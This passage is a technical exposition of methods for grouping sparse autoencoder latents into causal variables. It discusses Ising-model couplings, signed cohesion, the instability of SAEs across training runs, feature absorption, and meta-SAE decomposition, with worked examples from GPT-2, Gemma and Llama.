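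Bhalla and colleagues prove that good reconstruction implies capture under certain conditions, mainly that every pair of decoder directions has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of dimensions. For a plane (k = 2), the limit is 1/3. Seven directions spaced evenly around a weekday circle exceed it, because neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.62. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder and allows negative activations. It shows that a suitable dictionary can achieve capture, but gives little reason to expect it in a trained SAE.

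### An Ising model of which latents are active

To find groups in any of the three regimes, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. They reduce each latent's activation to a switch, with s_i = +1 if latent i is active and s_i = −1 if it is not. The model assigns a probability to every possible pattern of switches:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i\, s_i\Big).$$

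The field h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and the coupling J_ij accounts for the direct link between latents i and j. A positive coupling raises the probability of patterns in which the two latents agree, and a negative coupling raises the probability of patterns in which they differ.

Couplings have a simple meaning in terms of odds. Given the state of every other latent, the model's probability that latent i is active is

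$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{rest}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2(h_i + \sum_{j} J_{ij}\, s_j)\big)}.$$

Switching latent j on therefore multiplies the odds on latent i by exp(4J_ij). If the model has only two latents, this gives the coupling directly from the table of counts:

$$J = \frac{1}{4} \ln \frac{n_{11}\, n_{00}}{n_{10}\, n_{01}}.$$

For the pair of latents that shared 50 of their 100 tokens, the coupling is 1.32. For Monday and Thursday, n₁₁ is zero and the coupling is minus infinity, no matter how little text we have. A common correction adds half a token to every cell of the table, which gives −0.18. Activity in one latent then halves the odds that the other is active, which is a weak effect for two latents that were never active together.

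The Ising model's advantage is that each coupling relates two latents while holding the others constant. Suppose a latent for recipes is active on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, and latents for olive oil and baking times are each active on 200 of those 1,000. The olive oil and baking time latents are both active on 40 tokens. That is ten times as many as expected by chance across the whole text, but exactly as many as expected within the recipes (200 × 200 / 1,000). Pointwise mutual information would link the two strongly, but their coupling is zero in an Ising model that includes the recipe latent.

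Holding other latents constant also strengthens genuine exclusions. If the dictionary has a general latent that is active on all 700 weekday tokens, only those tokens are informative about the coupling between Monday and Thursday. With the same half-token correction, the coupling changes from −0.18 to −0.92, so when one latent is active, the odds that the other is active are now about 40 times lower.

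This works only for influences that have latents in the dictionary. If no latent is active on recipes in general, olive oil and baking times keep a positive coupling, just as they had a high co-firing score. Conditioning can also remove exclusions that a researcher needs. Suppose each country's latent is active only when its continent's is. If the latent for Asia is active and the one for North America isn't, Canada's must be inactive, whether or not Japan's is active. The coupling between Japan and Canada is then zero, although both are values of "country". Japan would still have a negative coupling with China, because the continent doesn't determine which of the two is present.

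### Fitting the couplings and finding groups

Fitting the model exactly would require a sum over every possible pattern of active latents, and even 512 latents have 2⁵¹² of those. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise the pseudo-likelihood, which replaces the probability of the whole pattern with a product of simpler ones:

$$\sum_{\text{tokens}} \sum_i \ln P(s_i \mid \text{all other latents}).$$

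Each inner term is a logistic regression that predicts whether one latent is active from the activity of all the others. The fitting procedure keeps the matrix symmetric, so the coupling between Monday and Thursday is the same in both directions.

With so many possible couplings, some would appear strong by accident. A regularisation penalty pushes them toward zero, and Bhalla and colleagues set its strength with the extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC). For one latent's regression on n tokens with m latents in total, the standard form of this criterion is

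$$EBIC = -2\ell + q \ln n + 2\gamma q \ln(m - 1),$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood and q is the number of nonzero couplings. The lowest score wins. The last term, for which they use γ = 0.5, raises the price of a coupling when there are more candidates to choose from.

With a million tokens and 512 latents, each additional coupling adds a penalty of about 20 points. For two latents that never co-activate, a negative coupling gains roughly two points for each co-activation that the rest of the model predicts. It is therefore worth including only if the model predicts about 10 or more co-activations, which is close to the requirement in the simple test above. The Ising model also has too little data on rare latents, except where related latents raise the predicted number of co-activations.

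Bhalla and colleagues then take the absolute value of every coupling and apply Louvain clustering, which divides a network into communities whose internal links are stronger than we would expect from each member's total links. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so strong exclusion links two latents as strongly as strong co-firing does. The weekday latents can therefore form a group even if no two of them ever fire together. As a check, they look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few principal components of a group's activations, which indicates a low-dimensional shape.

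The Japan and Asia features fire together because they describe the same place, while the Japan and China features exclude each other because they represent alternative countries. Grouping by absolute couplings ignores this difference in sign and can put all three features in one community, which would merge the variables "country" and "continent".

The signs are still available after clustering. Bhalla and colleagues summarise them with signed cohesion, the average sign over all pairs in a group G:

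$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b \,\in\, G} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

Cohesion runs from −1, when every pair of latents is mutually exclusive, to +1, when every pair fires together. For example, seven weekday latents form 21 pairs, so if 19 couplings are negative and 2 are positive, cohesion is (2 − 19)/21 = −0.81. A group is classified as shattered if it has many more latents than dimensions and its cohesion is at or below a chosen threshold −τ. It is captured if it has as many latents as dimensions and its cohesion is at least τ. A large group with cohesion between −τ and τ is diluted.

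| Invented group | Negative couplings | Positive couplings | Zero couplings | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weekday latents | 19 | 2 | 0 | −0.81 |
| The same, with 12 negative couplings reduced to zero | 7 | 2 | 12 | −0.24 |
| Seven weekday latents and a hub that co-fires with each | 19 | 9 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Four latents at the ends of two axes | 2 | 4 | 0 | +0.33 |

Cohesion is easy to misread. Regularisation can make an exclusive group look diluted when the text is too short to support some of its couplings. One extra latent can do the same, such as the hub for missing spaces that Clarke and colleagues found in GPT-2's weekday group. The compact four-latent encoding of a circle also gets an intermediate score. In these cases, the signs of the individual couplings are more useful than their average. A latent with positive couplings to a set of mutually exclusive latents is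 probably not one of the values, so a researcher could leave it out of the swap.

### Forty-eight known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They used 48 shapes, six variants of each of eight types, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and line segments. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled it to the same typical size as the others, so that large shapes would not dominate the training. Each example was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained nine TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million examples, with 3 to 25 latents allowed to be active at once.

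The capture score was computed by selecting decoder directions one at a time, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance in a shape, and then measuring how well the selected latents' actual activations reconstructed the shape. The score peaked when the SAE had about four active latents and fell with either fewer or more. The SAE split shapes among unrelated groups when very few latents were active, and used redundant latents at every point when many were.

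The couplings were clearest at a different setting, with about 8 to 16 active latents, where Bhalla and colleagues found clean blocks when they arranged the coupling matrix by shape. With fewer active latents, several shapes shared the same latents and the blocks were faint. With more, single shapes split into several blocks. A likely reason is that the shapes have between one and four dimensions, with an average of about 2.6, so four shapes need 10 or 11 active latents for each dimension to have its own. With four active latents, each shape gets one on average, so the latents for a shape can seldom all be active together, as capture requires.

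In the favourable range, decoding the activity of the recovered groups reproduced the circles, spheres and other shapes without labels. This is good evidence that the couplings contain the necessary information, but the conditions were easier than in a language model. The shapes' dimensions add up to about 126, and 128 were available, whereas a language model has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues also chose the four shapes at random, so the data lacked the associations between features that misled activity-based grouping in Jerpelea and Ananthram's test.

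### Nine latents and five measures

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. They compared five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and collected activations for nine concepts, including age, temperature, location, sentence length and political bias. They place these SAEs mostly in the diluted regime, because reconstructing a concept took many more latents than the concept had dimensions.

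This is a problem for the clustering method because Bhalla and colleagues expect diluted groups to be harder to separate than captured and shattered groups, which they expect to form clear communities because their couplings have a consistent pattern. They describe grouping features after training as possible but unreliable, a workaround until SAEs can represent whole shapes.

They then compared five measures of similarity between latents on three concepts: colours, days and temperature. For each concept, they took the three latents that a supervised procedure had ranked highest, giving nine latents and 36 pairs. A good measure should be high for the 9 pairs within a concept and low for the 27 pairs between concepts.

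| Measure | What it compares | Separation of the three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Directions | Failed |
| Pearson correlation | Activation strengths | Failed |
| Pointwise mutual information | Joint activity relative to chance | Not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | Probability that one latent is active, given the other | Among the clearest |
| Ising coupling | Joint activity with the other latents held constant | Among the clearest |

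Nine latents are too few to support broad conclusions. Three latents cannot represent all seven days separately, and separating days, colours and temperatures is an easy test because they appear in fairly different texts. The way the latents were selected may also put decoder cosine at a disadvantage. If the top latents come from the same one-at-a-time procedure as in the capture measurements, each was chosen to explain what the earlier ones did not, which favours dissimilar directions. Engels and colleagues did find weekday groups by cosine in GPT-2 and Mistral.

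Conditional co-activation separates the concepts, which it can do only if latents within a concept are sometimes active together. If the three day latents excluded each other completely, their conditional co-activation would be zero, the same as for a day latent and a colour latent that are never active together. The comparison therefore supports the use of joint activity and fits the diagnosis of dilution, but it provides little evidence about how well the Ising model groups latents that are never active together.

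A theoretical result supports using more than decoder direction to group features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that how similar two latents' decoder directions are does not constrain how similar their activity is, or vice versa, even in an SAE with perfect reconstruction. Two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together.

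They also study a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when we ablate each latent. For latents i and j, let e_i(x) and e_j(x) be these changes on input x. The similarity is

$$\frac{E[\,e_i(x) \cdot e_j(x)\,]}{\sqrt{E\|e_i(x)\|^2\; E\|e_j(x)\|^2}}.$$

Ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. If the Monday and Thursday latents are never active together, ablating at least one of them has no effect on any given input, so their causal similarity is always zero, however important both are for naming the next day. Adding this causal measure would therefore not help find mutually exclusive values. An interchange intervention avoids the problem because it removes one value and inserts the other in the same edit.

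Bhalla and colleagues also ran the full method without labels on one SAE with 32,768 latents, about 64 of them active per token. It recovered communities for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they had not looked for, which tracked uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. Their examples do not include the weekdays. The uncertainty community could suggest a useful hypothesis about how Llama represents uncertainty, but activity alone can't establish that Llama uses that community.

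The causal experiments in the same paper did not use these groups. For concepts such as temperature, Bhalla and colleagues found the principal components of Llama's activations, averaged the points for each range of values, and chose steps between successive averages. When they added the corresponding shifts to the activation for a base prompt, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. This is evidence that the shape of the activations matters for Llama's output. But the experiment used labelled values to locate the averages, and it edited principal components rather than the recovered latents. A group could match the shape and still omit a latent needed for the swap.

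### Whether another SAE would give the same group

If groups depend on chance differences in SAE training, a causal variable built from them might too. Individual latents do vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

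SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, while smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents, shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so they were not simply noise. Agreement improved with longer training but fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active latents. Older ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs.

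Bhalla and colleagues suggest that part of this instability comes from different ways of covering the same shape. This explanation works better for some shapes than others. If two SAEs each cover a circle with seven evenly spaced latents, but one set is rotated by half a step, every latent is still within 26 degrees of one in the other set. The cosine between them is 0.90, so all seven would pass the decoder part of the test. If the SAEs instead cover a sphere with six latents each, one at each end of three perpendicular axes, a direction midway between the axes has a cosine of only 0.58 with the nearest latents. A rotated set can therefore contain latents with no match even though both sets cover the same sphere.

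Bhalla and colleagues tested whether SAEs agree at the level of concepts by comparing them with optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Decoder directions agreed only weakly across SAEs, and activations on random text agreed slightly more. Agreement was strong when they limited the inputs to examples of a single concept, which means that different SAEs arranged those examples in much the same way while using different latents.

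This agreement is encouraging for causal variables, because a swap depends on the group carrying the right value, not on any particular latent. But the agreement is partly unavoidable, because an SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their arrangement somewhere in its latents, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. An unsupervised method might still select groups that don't match across two SAEs.

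One-to-one matching can also miss a group of latents when another SAE divides the same activity differently. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse a case in which one SAE has a single latent and another splits its activity among several latents that share its direction but are never active together. If there are seven equally strong parts, each has an activity similarity of √(1/7), or about 0.38, with the original. Their transport method assigns a seventh of the original latent to each part, so the group accounts for all of it, whereas one-to-one matching would pair the original with at most one part.

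### Exclusions created by the SAE

Because mutual exclusivity is a relation between latents, it can arise in the SAE even if the model's own features overlap. The standard training objective encourages this. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that every pair of latents must meet when the SAE has reached a minimum of its loss. Let z_j be the activation of latent j, with average z̄_j. Over all tokens on which latent i is inactive, the quantity

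$$\frac{z_j - \bar{z}_j}{\bar{z}_j}$$

covers some range, and the negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must fall within it.

Rival values such as Monday and Thursday easily satisfy the condition. While the Monday latent is inactive, the Thursday latent is sometimes inactive, which gives −1, and sometimes strongly active, which gives a large positive number, so any cosine is allowed. A hierarchy does not satisfy the condition, because if a latent for labradors is active only when a latent for dogs is, the only value on tokens where the dog latent is inactive is −1. The cosine must then be exactly 1, so the two latents must have the same direction.

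The SAE can restore stability by giving each breed its own latent and having no general dog latent, or by keeping the dog latent only for dogs that no other latent covers, which is called feature absorption. Either way, the hierarchy becomes a set of mutually exclusive latents. Dorrell tested 3,700 frequently active latents in a GPT-2 SAE and found no pair that broke the condition on text like the training data. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, one latent was active every time a French word for "as" or "like" activated another, although the two had not been nested in the training text.

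This weakens the earlier case for conditioning on related latents. The general weekday latent that strengthened the Monday–Thursday coupling to −0.92 is the kind that the objective tends to remove, since each day's latent would be active only when the general one was. The same applies to continent latents that are active for every country in the continent. On text like the training data, the dictionary may lack the general latents needed to tell which exclusions matter. The results on other languages also mean that couplings describe how latents behave on a particular corpus, so a researcher should check whether a group holds on different text.

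In the earlier example of absorption, from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent for "short" replaced the one for initial S. *A is for Absorption* tests the causal role of the "short" latent. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe learned for initial S, about a fifth of the main S latent's cosine. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the S latent normally was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction.

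Ablating the "short" latent reduced Gemma's preference for the correct first letter more than ablating any other latent did. When the researchers removed the S direction from the latent before ablating it, the effect disappeared. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure counts only cases where one absorbing latent dominates, so it probably misses others.

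The word "short" starts with S, but the "starts with S" and "short" latents look like rival values if judged only by their activity. Grouping by absolute couplings could therefore put them together. If we instead group only the 26 first-letter latents and copy their values from "short" to "dog", the edit removes D but adds nothing for S, because the S latent was inactive on "short". Including the "short" latent would transfer S along with the meaning of the word. No set of whole latents in this dictionary copies only the first letter from "short". Decoder cosine would be of little help in detecting this problem, since a value of 0.12 is far below the thresholds used for clustering.

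A limit on the number of active latents can also create exclusions. A TopK SAE keeps exactly k latents per token, so keeping one leaves less room for the others. If the k latents were chosen at random, any two would be active together about 1 − 1/k times as often as independent latents. The reduction is 25% for k = 4 but only 1.6% for k = 64, so the average effect in a typical language-model SAE is small. It can be much larger for two weak latents that often rank near the cutoff, where there may be room for only one. The BatchTopK SAEs in *MetaSAEs* fix the average at 64 active latents per token across a batch, so a token with many strong latents can keep more than 64. For any pair that appears exclusive, a researcher can check whether both latents had positive activations before the SAE discarded the smaller ones.

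The opposite mistake is to reject a valid group because its values sometimes appear together. After "open from Monday to Thursday", a model may represent both days on one token. In the prompt "Three days from Monday is", the last token may represent Monday as the starting day and Thursday as the answer. The two days are values of different variables, but the SAE may use the same day latents for both. A few such tokens can change the sign of a coupling. The values below continue the invented example, with 0.5 added to the token count in every cell.

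| Monday and Thursday latents | Coupling over all 10,000 tokens | Coupling over weekday tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never active together | −0.18 | −0.92 |
| Active together on 5 tokens | +0.44 | −0.30 |

Over the whole text, the day latents appear to activate together more often than chance, with five co-activations against one expected. Among weekday tokens alone, they still look like alternatives, because five is well below the 14 expected. Tokens where two days are active also complicate a swap, because copying all seven latents changes both the starting day and the answer. Testing the group at the day's own token, before the model has computed an answer, avoids this overlap.

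## Decomposing features with a second autoencoder: the Einstein example

Methods based on decoder angles and firing patterns compare whole latents. Decomposition splits each latent's decoder direction into parts and groups the latents that share a part. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, did this by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE's latents are called meta-latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used the method to argue that SAE latents are not basic units.

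### Training on directions instead of tokens

The first SAE had 49,152 latents and was trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE's training data were therefore 49,152 vectors, one per latent, and no text. It rebuilds the decoder direction of latent i as

$$d_i = \sum_k a_{ik}\, m_k + b' + e_i.$$

Here m_k is the direction of meta-latent k, a_ik is its non-negative activation on latent i, b′ is a learned offset and e_i is the error. Training minimises the squared length of the errors, with a limit on the average number of active meta-latents per latent.

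Leask and colleagues used 2,304 meta-latents, averaging four active per latent. They trained for 2,000 passes because the training set was so small. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of the variance of random vectors in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Training those directions would raise that figure somewhat, but the gap is large enough to indicate that GPT-2's latents share many components.

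The sharing depends on the meta-SAE being small. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a meta-SAE with 49,152 meta-latents could copy every latent. With 2,304, each meta-latent is active on an average of about 85 latents (49,152 × 4 / 2,304), which form a candidate group.

### What the Einstein latent is made of

One of the 49,152 latents responds to references to Albert Einstein. Bussmann and colleagues list six meta-latents for it.

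| Meta-latent | Activation on the Einstein latent |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Five of these describe Einstein and the sixth describes the spelling of his name. The physics is slightly inaccurate, since electricity stands in for relativity and quantum mechanics, which are rarer concepts. The list is also incomplete. If the six directions were perpendicular, they would account for about 37% (the sum of their squared activations) of the Einstein direction. Bussmann and colleagues say the rest may be unique to Einstein or may be decomposable too.

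Einstein therefore belongs to six groups at once. The latents closest to the Einstein latent by cosine are different, and include "physics" (0.50), famous scientists and philosophers (0.49), "astronomer" (0.47) and Thomas Edison (0.47). Physics and Edison have almost the same cosine, but only Edison belongs in the group for a causal variable such as "the person mentioned", because he is an alternative to Einstein while physics is a property of him. The meta-latents in the table are all properties, so a researcher would look for alternatives such as Edison among the other latents that share them.

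Other decompositions are less tidy. The latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, activities and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, unexpectedly, Californian cities. Bussmann and colleagues call their examples slightly cherry-picked. Their most common meta-latent is active on about 980 latents, or 2% of the dictionary, and has no clear meaning.

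Leask and colleagues tested interpretability on a larger scale. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from texts that activated it, then described each meta-latent from the latents on which it was active. It was then given the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's description from five options, four of which described random latents. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

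This shows that the descriptions contain relevant information, but the test is easy. Random alternatives usually concern another topic, so knowing only that a latent relates to science could be enough to identify it. The description of each meta-latent was also based on the latents in its group, including the one GPT-4o-mini later had to identify.

### Three colours, three shapes and nine latents

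Leask and colleagues use an imaginary network to explain why decoder directions have parts. The network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because representing a blue square then takes one active latent instead of two.

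Suppose the six underlying directions are perpendicular and have length one, and the activation vector for a blue square is the sum of "blue" and "square". With one latent per direction, reconstructing it takes a total activation of 2.0. A single "blue square" latent halfway between the two directions needs only 1.41, so a penalty on total activation favours the nine combinations, as Dalili and Mahdavi's argument predicts. A limit on the number of active latents also favours them, because using one latent instead of two allows another to be active.

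The nine latents defeat the earlier grouping methods.

| Pair of latents | Cosine | Fire together | Shared meta-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square and blue circle | 0.5 | Never | Blue |
| Blue square and red square | 0.5 | Never | Square |
| Blue square and red circle | 0 | Never | None |

A cosine threshold of 0.5 links each latent to four others and puts all nine in one cluster, while a slightly higher threshold isolates every latent. Grouping by co-firing also leaves every latent isolated, and grouping by mutual exclusivity links them all. At best, these methods recover a single variable with nine values, "coloured shape", without separating it into colour and shape.

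A meta-SAE with six meta-latents, two active at a time, can rebuild all nine directions exactly. For "blue square", the meta-latents "blue" and "square" each have an activation of 0.71. "Blue" is active on the blue circle, square and triangle, and "square" is active on the red, green and blue squares. This produces six groups of three latents, with each latent in two groups.

A partition would lose the information in these overlaps. Spectral and Louvain clustering put each latent in a single group, so "blue square" would have to go with either the blue shapes or the squares, even though it is needed in accounts of both colour and shape.

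Overlapping groups also need a different swap. Suppose the base shows a blue square and the source a red circle, and we want to copy only the colour, which should give a red square. No choice among the nine latents does this. Copying both active latents gives a red circle, copying only the "blue square" latent removes the object, and copying only the "red circle" latent leaves two objects in the activation.

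The meta-latents make this edit possible in principle. Substituting the decomposition of d_i into the first SAE's reconstruction gives each meta-latent a strength on every input,

$$c_k(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\, a_{ik},$$

and a set K of meta-latents can then be swapped in the same way as a group of latents:

$$x_{new} = x_{base} + \sum_{k \in K} \big(c_k(source) - c_k(base)\big)\, m_k.$$

In the example, the "blue square" latent has an activation of 1.41, so the strengths of "blue" and "square" are both 1.41 × 0.71 = 1.0. If K contains the three colours, the edit removes blue at 1.0, adds red at 1.0 and leaves the square unchanged. In a real dictionary, the edit would also leave the errors e_i unchanged, and with 45% of the variance unexplained, they could retain much of the old colour.

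### Joining blue, red and green

The set K in this swap had to contain all three colours, but the meta-SAE returns six separate meta-latents. "Blue" is one value of the variable "colour", just as a Monday latent is one value of the variable "day". A further step must group the blue meta-latent with red and green and separate it from the shapes.

Mutual exclusivity does this in the example if we count latents instead of tokens. "Blue" and "red" are each active on three of the nine latents and never on the same one, so their phi is −0.5. "Blue" and "square" share one latent, which is the number expected by chance, so their phi is zero. Linking the exclusive pairs gives two sets of three meta-latents, one for colour and one for shape.

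This calculation would not work on GPT-2's dictionary. Two meta-latents that are each active on 85 of 49,152 latents share 0.15 latents on average if they are independent, so finding no overlap is almost no evidence that they are mutually exclusive. Collecting more text, which helps when comparing latents, does not help here because the number of latents is fixed. A researcher could instead compare the strengths c_k(x), which vary from token to token and so provide as much data as the text does.

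A meta-latent can also group the values of a variable directly. In Bussmann and colleagues' decompositions, the latents for Paris and Tokyo share a meta-latent for references to cities, whose members are alternative answers to "which city?". A similar meta-latent for weekdays would group the seven day latents. But the meta-latent "blue" groups latents with the same colour and different shapes. The meta-SAE doesn't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to decide whether the members of a group are alternatives or share a value.

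### No single correct dictionary size

If wide SAEs combine concepts, a smaller one might be a better starting point. Leask and colleagues tested this with SAE stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. A drop in error means the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise means it duplicates information the smaller SAE already represented.

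"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" used eight GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Inserting a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one usually reduced the smaller SAE's error if the latent's highest decoder cosine similarity with the smaller SAE's latents was below about 0.7, and usually increased the error if it was above. In the 1,536-latent SAE, 657 latents were below this threshold when compared with the 768-latent SAE. One of them was a latent for "make sure", whose nearest counterpart had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Inserting all 657 cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

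Latents in the larger SAE that were above the threshold could replace their counterparts in the smaller one, usually with fewer latents active per token. Some were close to several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" would be to "blue" and "square". A larger SAE therefore adds concepts that a smaller one omits, but also recombines existing ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size yields a complete list of indivisible units, and advise choosing the size for the task. Representing the same variable may therefore require a group of latents in one SAE and a group of meta-latents in another.

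Bussmann and colleagues used meta-latents to follow one such change. They trained a single meta-SAE on the decoder directions of all eight SAEs. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" had only one meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, it split into seven latents. The ones they list all kept the original meta-latent, and most added others, such as those for verbs used as nouns or commands at the start of a sentence. The shared meta-latent therefore groups these latents together, but they differ in grammar and position, so swapping them all would change these along with the word.

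### Giving Tokyo the euro

Bussmann and colleagues also tried to edit GPT-2's knowledge of cities through meta-latents, using a simplified version of RAVEL, a benchmark whose tasks include changing a city's country or language. They chose Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, whose names and attributes are all single tokens. GPT-2 small is poor at stating such facts, so they compared the log-probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

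At every token, they first set the Tokyo latent to zero and the Paris latent to its usual level on texts about Paris. All four of Tokyo's attributes changed to those of Paris. This is close to an interchange intervention on a group of two latents, although a true interchange would copy the activation from one particular prompt.

Next, Bussmann and colleagues edited the composition of the Tokyo latent, which has four meta-latents: city references, names starting with T, references to Japan, and a suffix pattern. The Paris latent shares the first and has four others: French cities and regions, words in Romance languages, capital cities and, strangely, the letters "-us". In one edit, they removed the first three of Tokyo's meta-latents and added the one for Romance languages. The table shows the log-probability of Tokyo's answer minus that of Paris's, so a negative number means the Paris answer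 is more likely.

| Attribute | No edit | Paris latent replaces Tokyo latent | Edited meta-latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (Japan or France) | 5.79 | −9.32 | 0.99 |
| Language (Japanese or French) | 6.84 | −4.28 | −1.34 |
| Continent (Asia or Europe) | 2.44 | −1.30 | 1.25 |
| Currency (yen or euro) | 3.77 | −0.89 | −1.77 |

After the edit, GPT-2 favoured French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, but still placed the city in Japan and Asia. Replacing one city latent with the other could not produce this combination, because it changed all four attributes. However, the edit also affected the country: Japan fell from about 330 times as probable as France to less than three times as probable.

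The labels also don't explain the result. The edit removed the meta-latent for references to Japan, yet Japan remained the preferred country. In another edit, adding the "-us" meta-latent moved Tokyo to France, which Bussmann and colleagues find hard to explain. They found the working edits by trying all 256 combinations of the two cities' meta-latents (four to remove and four to add), so some could have succeeded by luck. The search produced only four of the 15 possible sets of changed attributes, and none changed only the country or only the continent.

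The experiment shows that parts of a decoder direction can have different effects on the output, but it is only weak evidence that a particular meta-latent carries a particular attribute. A stronger test would choose the meta-latents using one pair of cities and test the same ones on other pairs.

### Whether a smaller SAE would do as well

Meta-latents are much like the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. In an SAE with 3,072 latents trained on the same GPT-2 activations, the latents closest to the Einstein latent concerned physics and mathematics, scientists, prominent figures, Germany and astronomy, nearly the same topics as its meta-latents covered. Bussmann and colleagues also replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from small SAEs and retrained the encoder, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

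A researcher could therefore skip the second autoencoder and use sparse linear regression to express each large-SAE latent as a weighted sum of a few latents from a smaller SAE. Neel Nanda, a co-author, accepted this in the comments on *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. He had not checked, but expected many of the results to look similar. He said a meta-SAE has the mild advantages of taking much less compute to train than a small SAE and making the number of active parts easier to control. His main point was that latents can be decomposed, whichever method is used.

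This is a reasonable defence of the claim about latents, but the choice of method may matter for grouping. Bussmann and colleagues linked every pair of latents that shared a meta-latent. They then made a second set of links between latents that were close to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE, with the cosine threshold set to give an equal number of links. Only 28.92% of the links were the same, so similar components can produce quite different groups. The comparison used a cosine threshold, so it did not test whether sparse regression would agree better.

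A reader of the post observed that an ordinary SAE is trained on tokens, so common concepts dominate, whereas the meta-SAE is trained on every latent equally often. Seven weekday latents make up 0.014% of its training set, regardless of how often weekdays appear in text. A meta-latent for weekdays would apply to seven latents, compared with an average of 85, so learning one would improve reconstruction relatively little. The reader suggested sampling latents in proportion to their average activation on text, which would give common concepts more weight.

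### Training an SAE to resist decomposition

The methods so far take the first SAE as given, but *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes how it is trained. The first 2,048 of 65,536 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on. The smallest set has too few latents to give every combination of concepts its own, which encourages it to keep general concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, the decoder directions overlapped less than in ordinary SAEs, and the absorption rate for first letters fell from 0.49 to 0.05. The share of variance explained fell from 72% to 70%.

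In *MetaSAEs*, released in April 2026, Levinson instead trained the main SAE and a meta-SAE together, and penalised the main SAE for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE could rebuild. For latent i, the penalty is

$$p_i = \exp\big(-\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2 / \sigma^2\big),$$

where d̂_i is the meta-SAE's reconstruction. The main SAE's loss includes the average of these penalties multiplied by a weight λ. With σ² = 1 and directions of length one, a perfectly rebuilt direction costs 1.0, and one that the meta-SAE misses completely costs 0.37. Training alternated between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, which kept learning to decompose the new directions.

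The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. The comparison was an identical SAE trained alone.

| Measure | SAE trained alone | Trained with the penalty (λ = 0.3, σ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of phi between latents | 0.00227 | 7.5% lower |
| Interpretability score (−1 to 1) | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 9.3% higher |
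| Increase in GPT-2's prediction loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Levinson treats a low average phi as a sign that latents overlap less. The drop in phi was small, but it was many times larger than the variation between ordinary SAEs trained separately, so it is unlikely to be noise. The interpretability score measures how well a language model, given a description of a latent, can distinguish real activating examples from altered ones. The average score rose, but only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher than their counterparts. Raising λ to 1.0 made phi worse than in the SAE trained alone.

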